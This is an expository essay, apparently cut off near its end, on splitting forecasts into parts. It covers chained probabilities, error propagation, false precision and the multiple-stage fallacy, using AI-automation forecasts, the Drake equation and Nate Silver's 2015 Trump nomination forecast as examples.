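# Forecasting AI by Breaking Predictions into Parts: Benefits, Pitfalls and False Precision

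## What it means to break a forecast into parts

In judgmental decomposition, a forecaster splits a hard question into smaller ones, estimates an answer to each, and computes the answer to the original question from those estimates. For example, a company can forecast next year's sales by estimating the size of the market and its own share of it, then multiplying the two. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 called the procedure "the spirit of decision analysis". The alternative is a direct forecast, which psychologists also call holistic or global, where the forecaster estimates the answer to the original question in one step. Many of the best-known forecasts about AI are decomposed, including estimates of when machines will match human researchers and of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

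### An example

The question "Will AI do most software engineering by the end of 2030?" can't be answered until "most" is defined, because different measures give different answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the working hours of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) passed those of its human staff in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* But the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so hours are a poor guide to work done. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, uses a different test for its "Automated Coder" milestone, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Here "most" means more than half of all software engineering work in the United States, measured in the hours a human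 engineer would need to do it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks about this for a minute and answers 50%. That is a direct forecast. (Every probability and share in this example is invented.) She then tries again in three parts:

1. AI systems become able to do more than half of the work to a standard that employers accept: 80%.
2. If the systems are able, employers hand that work over to them: 70%.
3. If employers hand it over, the people who check and release software keep pace, so that the AI's work reaches finished products: 60%.

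Multiplied together, the three numbers give 0.336, or about 34%.

Some evidence suggests that these are separate questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and argue that AI compresses the execute layer while deciding and delivering resist automation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and used differences in when firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A forecaster who looked only at what the systems can do would miss this bottleneck.

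The forecaster now has two answers to the same question, 50% and 34%, so at least one of them doesn't match what she believes. Her first answer may have ignored the trouble with review, or her three conditions may leave out some other way for the event to happen.

### Four forms of decomposition

The simplest form is a product of quantities, often known as a Fermi estimate after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had a reputation for good approximate calculations from very little data:

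$$Q = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$$

Here $Q$ is the quantity in question and each $x$ is a quantity that the forecaster finds easier to judge. For the software question, $Q$ could be the share of the work that AI does in 2030. She might estimate that 90% of all the work is done at firms that use agents, that those firms give 70% of their work to the agents, and that the agents complete 80% of what they get. Her estimate of $Q$ is then $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.504$. This is an estimate of a share, and it has no probability attached until she also says how far off it could be.

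MacGregor and Armstrong explain the appeal of splitting an estimate into parts with a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people asked for its yearly circulation will say they have no idea, but they would reject a figure above 100 million or below 1,000, so they know more than they first thought. Splitting the question is a way to draw on that knowledge. MacGregor and Armstrong use "decomposition" only for parts that are multiplied together. They call a sum of parts, such as sales in the north plus sales in the south, disaggregation or segmentation. Other writers use "decomposition" for both.

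The three-part forecast above has a different form, a chain of conditions, in which every listed stage must come true. For stages $A_1$ to $A_n$ the formula is

$$P(\text{all}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is a conditional probability, the probability of $A_2$ assuming $A_1$ has happened, and it equals $P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2)$ divided by $P(A_1)$. In 80 of 100 imagined futures, AI systems become able to do the work, and in 56 of those 80, employers hand it over. The conditional probability of a handover is 56/80, or 70%. The unconditional probability is 56/100, or 56%, since employers hand nothing over to systems that can't do the job. It is easy to confuse the two. If the forecaster multiplied 0.8 by 0.56, she would count her doubt about ability twice and get 45% for the first two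 stages, when her own beliefs imply 56%.

With alternative routes, any one of several paths is enough for the outcome. If the routes succeed or fail independently of each other, the probability that at least one succeeds is one minus the probability that all of them fail:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The chain above described one route, in which existing employers hand over existing work. New firms with very few engineers might also take most of the market (say 16%). Or people who are not engineers might order so much software from AI systems that human engineers end up with a minority of a much larger total (say 8%). Business Today reports an early sign of something like this at Anthropic, where managers and other non-engineers increasingly write and deploy code. Combining 33.6%, 16% and 8% with the formula gives 49%, close to the direct forecast. The chain's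 estimate may therefore have been low because it covered only one of the three routes.

The 49% is slightly too high because the routes are not independent. All three fail if AI systems never become able to do the work. Ability is a shared cause, a fact that makes several parts of a forecast true or false together. A forecaster can correct for it by estimating the answer separately for a world with able systems and a world without them, then weighting each answer by the probability of that world. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines this procedure for unknown quantities, including how many such cases a forecaster should distinguish. With able systems, the invented numbers imply 42%, 20% and 10% for the three routes, and 58% for at least one of them. Without able systems, the probability is zero. The weighted answer is $0.8 \times 0.58 + 0.2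 \times 0$, about 47%. The correction is small here but can be very large, as the arithmetic in the next section shows.

The last form is a simulation whose inputs are judgments. The forecaster writes equations for how the parts affect one another over time and gives each input a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value for each input from its range, runs the equations forward, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). The forecast is the spread of the results. If 30% of the runs reach the milestone by 2030, the forecast gives it a 30% chance of being reached by then. Unlike a fixed list of factors, a simulation can represent feedback, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

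A small example is the eight-parameter model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa describes the assumptions behind the parameters as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. The much larger model he set out to simplify has 33 parameters. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), which presents that larger model, says that data support only some of the values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Although such models use equations and a computer, judgment supplies many of their inputs, so they belong in the same family as the three-line chain.

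### Accuracy, calibration and precision

To ask whether splitting a question improves a forecast, one needs a way to grade forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AI does most software engineering by the end of 2030, the 34% forecast scores $(0.34 - 1)^2$, or about 0.44, and the 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it does not, the 34% forecast scores about 0.12 and the 50% forecast again scores 0.25. We would learn little about the two methods from either result, and would need many questions to compare them, because events that a good forecaster puts at 34% should happen about one time in three.

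The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1. He gives ten actual forecasts that score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

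That unskilled forecaster would nonetheless have been perfectly calibrated. Forecasters are calibrated when events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance should occur. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones to some degree, but their probabilities were too high. Good forecasting requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the Brier score rewards both.

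A forecast is accurate if it is close to the truth, and precise if it gives a specific value or a narrow range. "Some time between 2027 and 2100" is quite possibly right, although it is much less precise than "March 2031", which is almost certainly wrong.

False precision means stating a forecast more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence supports. The Fermi estimate above came to 0.504, just over one half, and a careless forecaster might conclude that AI will do most of the work. But each factor was a guess. If the first were 0.85 instead of 0.9, which is also reasonable, the product would be 0.476, just under one half. Decomposition makes this mistake easy because multiplying guesses produces more digits than the guesses justify. Rounding removes the surplus digits but doesn't fix a range that is too narrow. That is the more serious danger in simulations, where the spread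 of the results reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put into the inputs and leaves out any factor the modeller forgot.

### Two separate claims

People recommend decomposition to make forecasts more accurate and to expose assumptions, so that others can check them and find where they disagree. They often conflate these two reasons. Lawrence and colleagues distinguished them in a 2006 review, which is quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. They wrote that many proposals rest either on "an act of faith" that breaking a task down is bound to improve accuracy or on the fact that it leaves "an audit trail". They found few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's holistic ones.

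Even in theory, breaking a forecast into parts should improve accuracy only under certain conditions. MacGregor and Armstrong say that the target should be hard to estimate, that errors in the parts should be proportionally smaller than the error in a direct estimate, and that the errors should not all be in the same direction. The 2006 review adds that splitting can make a forecast worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires the forecaster. Some of the studies it cites found gains, but most of these extended a series of past figures by estimating its trend and seasonal swings separately. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* points out that this is quite unlike multiplying probabilities for a one-off event, which critics argue reliably gives too low an answer.

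Breaking a forecast into parts makes it more transparent, even if the total is inaccurate. A reader persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor that better AI will not remove the human work of deciding and delivering might accept the 80% and the 70% in the three-part chain but replace the 60% with 10%, which lowers the total from 34% to about 6%. If he and the original forecaster compared only their totals, they would know that they disagreed but not why. Comparing the parts shows them that they disagree only about review and release. That sub-question is therefore a crux, meaning that its answer would change a forecast or narrow a disagreement. They can then look for evidence on it, and Chen and Stratton provide some.

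Something similar has happened with real models. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model*, which presents the 33-parameter model, describes modelling as a way to weigh considerations explicitly instead of "all in our head". Its makers published the parameters, so Kwa could report in the note for METR that one parameter alone might move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and could build a model without it. This openness is useful, but it doesn't show which of the two models is closer to the truth.

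Breaking a forecast into parts can also make it more accurate without making it more transparent. A forecaster may split a question privately, improve her estimate, and publish only the total. Even if she publishes the parts, a reader who sees "70%" beside a stage can dispute the number but may not know where it came from.

### Why AI forecasters use it

For many questions, a forecaster can start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Brier's colleagues, for example, used records of wet days. No such record exists for machines taking over a research profession, and AI forecasters have little else to rely on. Experts' direct answers vary a great deal with the wording of the question. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* reports that in one 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most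 intellectual work) was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Parts of the question are often easier to estimate because there are data on them, such as how fast computing power has grown and what happens to code review when firms adopt agents.

The other difficulty is that long-range forecasts take years to check. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, and after a few months she can see if it rains on only half the days she gave an 80% chance. Someone who forecasts an event for 2045 can't be scored until then, and may be scored only once. Splitting the question helps a little because some parts resolve early. For example, we will know whether AI systems can do most software tasks in a test well before we know whether AI or people do most of the work. How the parts fit together is harder to check. In METR's note, Kwa says he would have liked to test his model against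 the years before 2026, but that this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

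## How errors in the parts carry into the answer

Nobody can check a forecast about 2045 for many years, so it would help to know in advance whether splitting the question is likely to improve the answer. A forecaster can partly work this out with arithmetic. If she knows roughly how wrong her estimates of the parts are, and how much they tend to err in the same direction, she can calculate how wrong the combined estimate will be.

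### When a product beats a direct guess

Start with a Fermi estimate of a quantity $Q$, the product of $n$ parts. People's errors on such quantities are usually proportional, so a natural measure is the error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the truth is 100, an estimate of 50 and an estimate of 200 both have an error ratio of 2. Write each estimate as the true value multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon_i}$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the estimate is too high and negative if it is too low. Multiplying the estimates multiplies their errors, so the logarithms of the errors add:

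$$\ln \hat{Q} - \ln Q = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

Suppose that the errors average zero, that each has a standard deviation of $s$, and that every pair has a correlation of $r$. At $r = 0$, an error in one part tells us nothing about the error in another. At $r = 1$, all the parts are wrong by the same factor in the same direction. The variance of the sum consists of $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so its standard deviation is

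$$s_Q = s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)r}$$

The product beats a direct guess if $s_Q$ is smaller than the spread of the direct guess on the same logarithmic scale.

The next example compares a forecast built from four parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, with a direct guess typically wrong by a factor of 10. "Typically" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of estimates will be further out if the log errors follow a bell curve. The last column below shows how wrong each part could be before the direct guess did just as well.

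| Correlation between errors | Product typically wrong by | Largest error per part that still matches the direct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | about 9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 |

If the errors are independent, the product is much more accurate than the direct guess. At a correlation of 0.5 it is barely better, and above roughly 0.59 it is worse. The correlation matters more when there are more parts. Eight parts, each wrong by a factor of 2, give a product wrong by a factor of about 7 if the errors are independent and 64 if the correlation is 0.5. So splitting further helps only if the smaller parts are also easier to estimate. In one of MacGregor and Armstrong's problems, the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, people's estimates of each part varied as widely as their estimates of the total. The formula implies that a product of such parts will be worse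 than the direct guess unless the errors offset each other, and in the experiment it was worse.

Adding estimates is safer than multiplying them. The proportional error of a sum of positive parts is a weighted average of the errors in the parts, so it can't exceed the worst of them. If a company overestimates its sales in each of four regions by 20%, its total is 20% too high, but if it multiplies four factors that are each 20% too high, the result is 107% too high. This is why *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

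That last example also breaks the formula's assumption that errors average zero. An AI enthusiast may consistently overestimate both how many firms will use agents and how much work those firms will give them. Her errors then have a bias as well as a spread, and the bias compounds with each factor.

To use the formula, a forecaster needs the typical error of each part, the typical error of her direct guess, and the correlation. She might learn the first two from her record on similar questions, if she has one. A common substitute is the spread of several people's estimates, but people who have all read the same mistaken source can agree and still be wrong. The correlation is harder to estimate because doing so requires many sets of part-estimates whose true values are known. MacGregor and Armstrong concede that their conditions for successful decomposition "are not easy to specify in operational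 terms." There is also reason to expect correlated errors in AI forecasting, because forecasters borrow assumptions from each other, as Kwa did for his METR model.

A forecaster can compute the break-even correlation, 0.59 in the example, and judge whether the true correlation is plausibly lower. If one belief, such as "AI progress will stay fast", drives all four of her estimates, the true correlation may well be at least that high.

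### Random error in conditional estimates

A different calculation applies when the forecaster averages estimates made for different background events, such as the worlds with and without able AI systems in the software example. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) models this case using an idea from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits. If someone could answer the same question many times with no memory of her earlier answers, her answers would vary. The model therefore treats each answer as a fixed "true score" plus a random error. It assumes that errors in the probabilities of the background events are unrelated to errors in the conditional probabilities, though errors within either group may be correlated.

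Suppose there are two possible backgrounds. The first has probability $b$, and the probability of the target event is $p_1$ in the first and $p_2$ in the second. Let $\sigma$ be the random error in $b$, $\tau$ the random error in each conditional probability, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two conditional errors. Leaving out one very small term, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\sigma_P^2 \approx \tau^2\left[b^2 + (1-b)^2 + 2b(1-b)\rho\right] + \sigma^2(p_1 - p_2)^2$$

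In an invented example, a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a company will double its use of AI agents next year. She thinks there is a 50% chance that prices will fall, a 70% chance of doubling if they do, and a 30% chance if they don't, which gives 50% overall. Each of these estimates would vary by about 10 percentage points from one occasion to the next, and so would a direct estimate of the overall probability. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate varies by only about 8 points, because errors in the parts partly cancel in a weighted average, unlike in a product.

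The gain disappears if her two conditional errors are perfectly correlated, because nothing cancels and the combined estimate varies by about 11 points, more than the direct answer. It also varies by about 11 points if the errors are independent but her conditional estimates are 90% and 10%, because the background event then matters so much that most of her uncertainty about prices carries into the answer. So decomposition reduces random error when the forecaster can judge the components more precisely than the target, and can estimate well the probability of any background event that makes a large difference. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, likewise find that the conventional advice on choosing background events holds when the estimates of their probabilities are reasonably precise. They compare the problem to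 stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups of similar people and samples each group.

In the model of Ravinder and colleagues, adding more background events helps only up to a point, and even this may be optimistic. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) argues that earlier analyses were wrong to hold the precision of each estimate constant as the number of events grew, because this is unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. A forecaster who distinguishes ten scenarios instead of two presumably knows less about each. When the paper lets precision change with the number of events, it finds that splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and sometimes helps only near the best number of events.

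The analysis so far covers only random error, not bias. It measures error against the "true score", which is the forecaster's own long-run average answer and may be far from the truth. Someone who says 70% every time she is asked, when 40% would be right, has no random error. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) make the same distinction in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, noting that judgments can be inconsistent in systematic or random ways and then analysing only the random kind. Experiments are needed to find out whether more consistent probabilities are also more accurate. Kleinmuntz proposed some in a research plan that aimed to estimate both kinds of error.

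One advantage of the model is that a forecaster can partly measure its inputs. She can answer the same questions again a month later and see how much her answers change, although she may remember some of them. She should also consider averaging three independent direct answers, which is simpler and takes as many judgments as the combined estimate in the example. Averaging would reduce the random error from 10 points to about 6, compared with 8 points when she split the question.

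### Single numbers and distributions

Multiplying one best guess per part loses information even if every guess is reasonable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this clearly. In 1950, Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. People usually approach this question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use it choose a single number for each factor.

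Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and that the factors are independent. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. Using that figure, we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the probability of finding none would be about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

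A Monte Carlo simulation of the same calculation, using the whole range of each factor, produced an empty galaxy 21.45% of the time. Multiplying the best guesses had made that outcome look impossible.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. That average doesn't show how much the simulated galaxies differ. If all nine factors are near 0.2, the galaxy holds about 50,000 civilisations, and a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the mean. The median is about 9, and more than four-fifths of the simulated galaxies should fall below the mean. If several factors are low, life can be so rare that the galaxy is probably empty.

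What the product of best guesses represents depends on what kind of guesses they are. If they are means and the uncertainties are independent, the product is the mean. If they are medians and the uncertainty about each part is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product is the median, and the mean is higher. How much higher depends on the spread:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{s_Q^2/2}$$

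This holds when the log of the product follows a bell curve. For the four parts uncertain by a factor of 2, the mean is 2.6 times the median if the errors are independent and about 47 times the median if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, two forecasters who agree on every input could publish answers about 47 times apart if one reports the median and the other the mean.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a distribution meant to reflect current scientific knowledge. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that the expected number in a galaxy like ours is below one. To rely less on their own judgment, they also drew each factor at random from the estimates in the published literature. This gave a mean of 53 million, a median of 100, and a 30% chance of a number below one.

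Most of the result comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins on suitable planets. The distribution for it has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Its centre is a judgment call, although the high value used works against the paper's conclusion. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, there is still a 41% chance that the number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one. Anyone applying this method therefore has to know how likely very low values are, and there is usually least evidence about that part of a distribution. I would not put much weight on the difference between 52% and, say, 40%. The finding that an empty galaxy should not surprise us is much more reliable, because it holds even when the inputs change a lot.

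The paper's main calculation treats the factors as independent, though it acknowledges earlier work by Häggström and Verendel showing that strong enough correlations can affect related arguments. It tested two possible links between the factors, the spread of life between planets and sterilising gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects.

How much of this carries over to AI depends on the question. Replacing numbers with distributions doesn't change the probability of a single event if the uncertainties are independent. In the software example, if the forecaster finds 70% and 90% equally plausible for the first stage, her probability for that stage is still 80% and the probability of the whole chain is still 34%. The result does change if her doubts about several stages are correlated. Suppose two stages either both have a probability of 90% or both have a probability of 10%, and she finds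 the two cases equally likely. Each stage averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the correct answer is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. Distributions also matter when the forecaster wants something other than a mean, such as the median date of a milestone or the chance that the risk is very low, which is one reason Froolow later used them to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

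### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Distributions for the inputs still take the equation for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what follows if it may be wrong. When a report calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, the number is really the probability of the disaster given that the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the soundness of the argument. Then

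$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A report might compute a 1 in a million risk of disaster using a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. If the risk is 1 in 100 when the model is flawed, the possibility of a flaw contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total risk. The possibility that the model is sound contributes almost exactly 1 in a million. The total is therefore about 1.1 in 100,000, or about eleven times the computed figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation would barely change the total unless it also made a flaw less likely.

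Ord and colleagues use retractions to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the top ones. Most serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They also cite errors by experts who had every reason to be careful. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

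Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for one collider put the risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far larger than the computed risk. For the Large Hadron Collider, one physicist spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

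Ord and colleagues argue that when a computed risk is close to zero, a flaw in the calculation is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. They also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. If a report computes a risk of 1 in a billion and their method raises it to 1 in a million, someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still estimate the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

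The answer depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues say few would dispute that we have very little idea what that probability is for the collider. Changing the 1 in 100 in the example to 1 in 10,000 lowers the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million, so the correction almost vanishes. A safety argument can also be flawed when the machine is safe. Two researchers found a gap in the collider analysis, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When they corrected it, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. The argument is therefore a good reason not to quote a tiny computed risk as the actual risk, but it doesn't provide a reliable figure to use instead.

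Independent lines of argument can reduce this problem. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that survived couldn't lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the existence of long-lived stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Using several arguments helps only to the extent that one mistake wouldn't undermine all of them, so correlation matters here as it does when multiplying the four estimates. If two models of AI progress share an assumption about how quickly AI speeds up research, they don't check that assumption independently.

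Most estimates of AI risk are above the range where the argument is strongest. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". For a computed risk of 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw hardly matters. But a long chain of conditions can still produce a tiny number, for instance if the forecaster has not conditioned each stage on the earlier ones or has missed a route to disaster, and then the argument applies in full.

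But a model of AI catastrophe is much less reliable than a calculation in particle physics, and its author might reasonably give it an even chance of being badly wrong. She then also needs a probability of catastrophe if the model fails, which she can get only from a direct forecast or another model. The resulting correction can be large in either direction. If that probability is 30%, the model's estimate of 10% rises to 20%, and if it is 2%, the estimate falls to 6%.

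## Multiplying probabilities stage by stage

The best-known case of a long chain producing too small a number is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver, who ran the election-forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, published it as "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, he listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put the overall chance at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

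### What the outcome shows

A 2% event happens one time in 50, so Trump's win doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, but it does count against it. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates who lost. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses Silver's later view that he should have started from 10 to 12%. Suppose we had thought beforehand that 2% and 12% were equally likely to be right. Trump's win was six times as probable under 12%, so the odds afterwards would be 6 to 1 in favour of 12%. These odds overstate the evidence, because people chose to discuss this forecast after it had failed, and hardly anyone writes a post-mortem on a 2% forecast for a candidate who then loses.

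The win also can't tell us which of the six numbers was wrong. We can learn more from the state of the race in late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original numbers gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his nomination at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy* therefore allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance and locates the probable mistake in the numbers for the later stages. If we replace those two numbers with the market's 75% and leave the other four at 50%, the total rises from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still a long shot. To reach 11%, the first four stages would have to go up to about 62% each. (The comparison isn't perfect, since traders in March knew how Trump had won as well as that he had.)

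Silver slowly revised his view during the race. In December he still wrote that the most difficult hurdles lay ahead, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. In early January he put Trump's chances at 12 or 13%, as Morris reports. "We didn't just get unlucky," he later wrote in a post that Business Insider quotes, adding that his early odds had not come from a statistical model.

### Failing to condition on the earlier stages

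In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He described three errors that make the product too low. The first was multiplying unconditional probabilities instead of the conditional ones the chain rule requires. He suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chance of collecting delegates by picturing him as he was in August 2015, rather than as a candidate who had already outlasted most of the field.

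This error is large when the stages have a shared cause. Suppose that a plan has five stages and that the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to it. In a favourable world each stage has a 90% chance of success, and in an unfavourable world each has a 30% chance. Each stage then has a 60% chance on average, and $0.6^5$ is 7.8%. But the world stays the same from one stage to the next, so the correct answer is

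$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3)^5 = 29.6\%$$

A forecaster gets the same answer from the chain rule if she updates after every stage, because each success makes it more likely that she is in the favourable world:

| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the successes so far | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of having passed every stage up to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
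| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

The power of the party's leaders may have been the shared cause in the Republican race. Many analysts believed the theory that "the party decides", meaning that party insiders effectively choose the nominee. Wang argues in *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* that commitment to this theory made it hard for them to accept what the polls showed. If the theory failed in 2016, several of Trump's stages became easier at once. Darrow (2016) reports in *Donald Trump’s Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver* that Silver himself compared Trump to a rule change that nobody had noticed and players had to infer as the game went on.

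Conditional probabilities can also be lower than unconditional ones. A candidate who wins the early states by spending all his money is less likely to win the later ones, so multiplying the unconditional probabilities would overestimate his chance of winning both. Yudkowsky's criticism assumes that success at one stage usually raises the chance of success at the next.

Forecasters who know the rule can still go wrong, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than experiencing one. If the forecaster in the example says 60% for the first stage and 70% for each later stage, she has partly allowed for the earlier successes, but her overall estimate is 14%, less than half the correct figure.

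*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), by a writer who posts as AronT, treats this as the real source of the trouble and suggests two reasons for it. First, a person's general beliefs, for example about how strongly incentives shape events, influence her estimates of many stages. When she imagines a stage turning out differently than she expected, she changes that one fact but not the general belief. Second, people often work through such a chain because somebody else expects a different result. If three stages in a row go the other person's way, he probably understands something that she doesn't, even if she can't tell what it is. AronT compares her to a trader who bets against the market on three companies on three days and loses each time. The trader should hesitate on the fourth day, even if her reasons for the bets were unrelated.

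This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. AronT claims only 75% confidence and reports finding no good evidence that staged estimates come out too low in practice. AronT notes that reviewers of one report on AI risk who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to others, but says this evidence deserves almost no trust. This correlation across reviewers also need not match the correlation within any one person's beliefs.

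### Avoiding probabilities near 100%

Yudkowsky also complains that people prefer moderate probabilities. Few readers would argue over whether a stage should get 85% or 95%, but across ten stages that choice changes the product by a factor of three, from 20% to 60%.

The more steps someone divides a process into, the closer to 100% each step's probability needs to be. If they split a stage with a 90% chance into ten smaller steps, each step needs a probability of about 99% to leave the total unchanged. A commenter on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, a 2012 post by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, calculated that someone who never goes above 99% for any step can't give a 100-step process more than a 37% chance. A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages, even if the probability for each stage looks reasonable.

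*Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this fallacy. The market's 75% for Trump in late March implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A reader who knows that 90% forecasts often come true less than 90% of the time might have rejected the figure for the convention.

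If the events to which a forecaster gives 95% happen 85% of the time, she should say 85% for each stage, and a final answer near 20% for ten stages may be right. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a moderate number reflects timidity or a fair view of her record. To find out, she would need many past forecasts at that level of confidence.

### Leaving out other routes

The remaining error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. The full calculation has two terms:

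$$P(\text{outcome}) = P(\text{all stages}) + P(\text{not all stages}) \times P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{not all stages})$$

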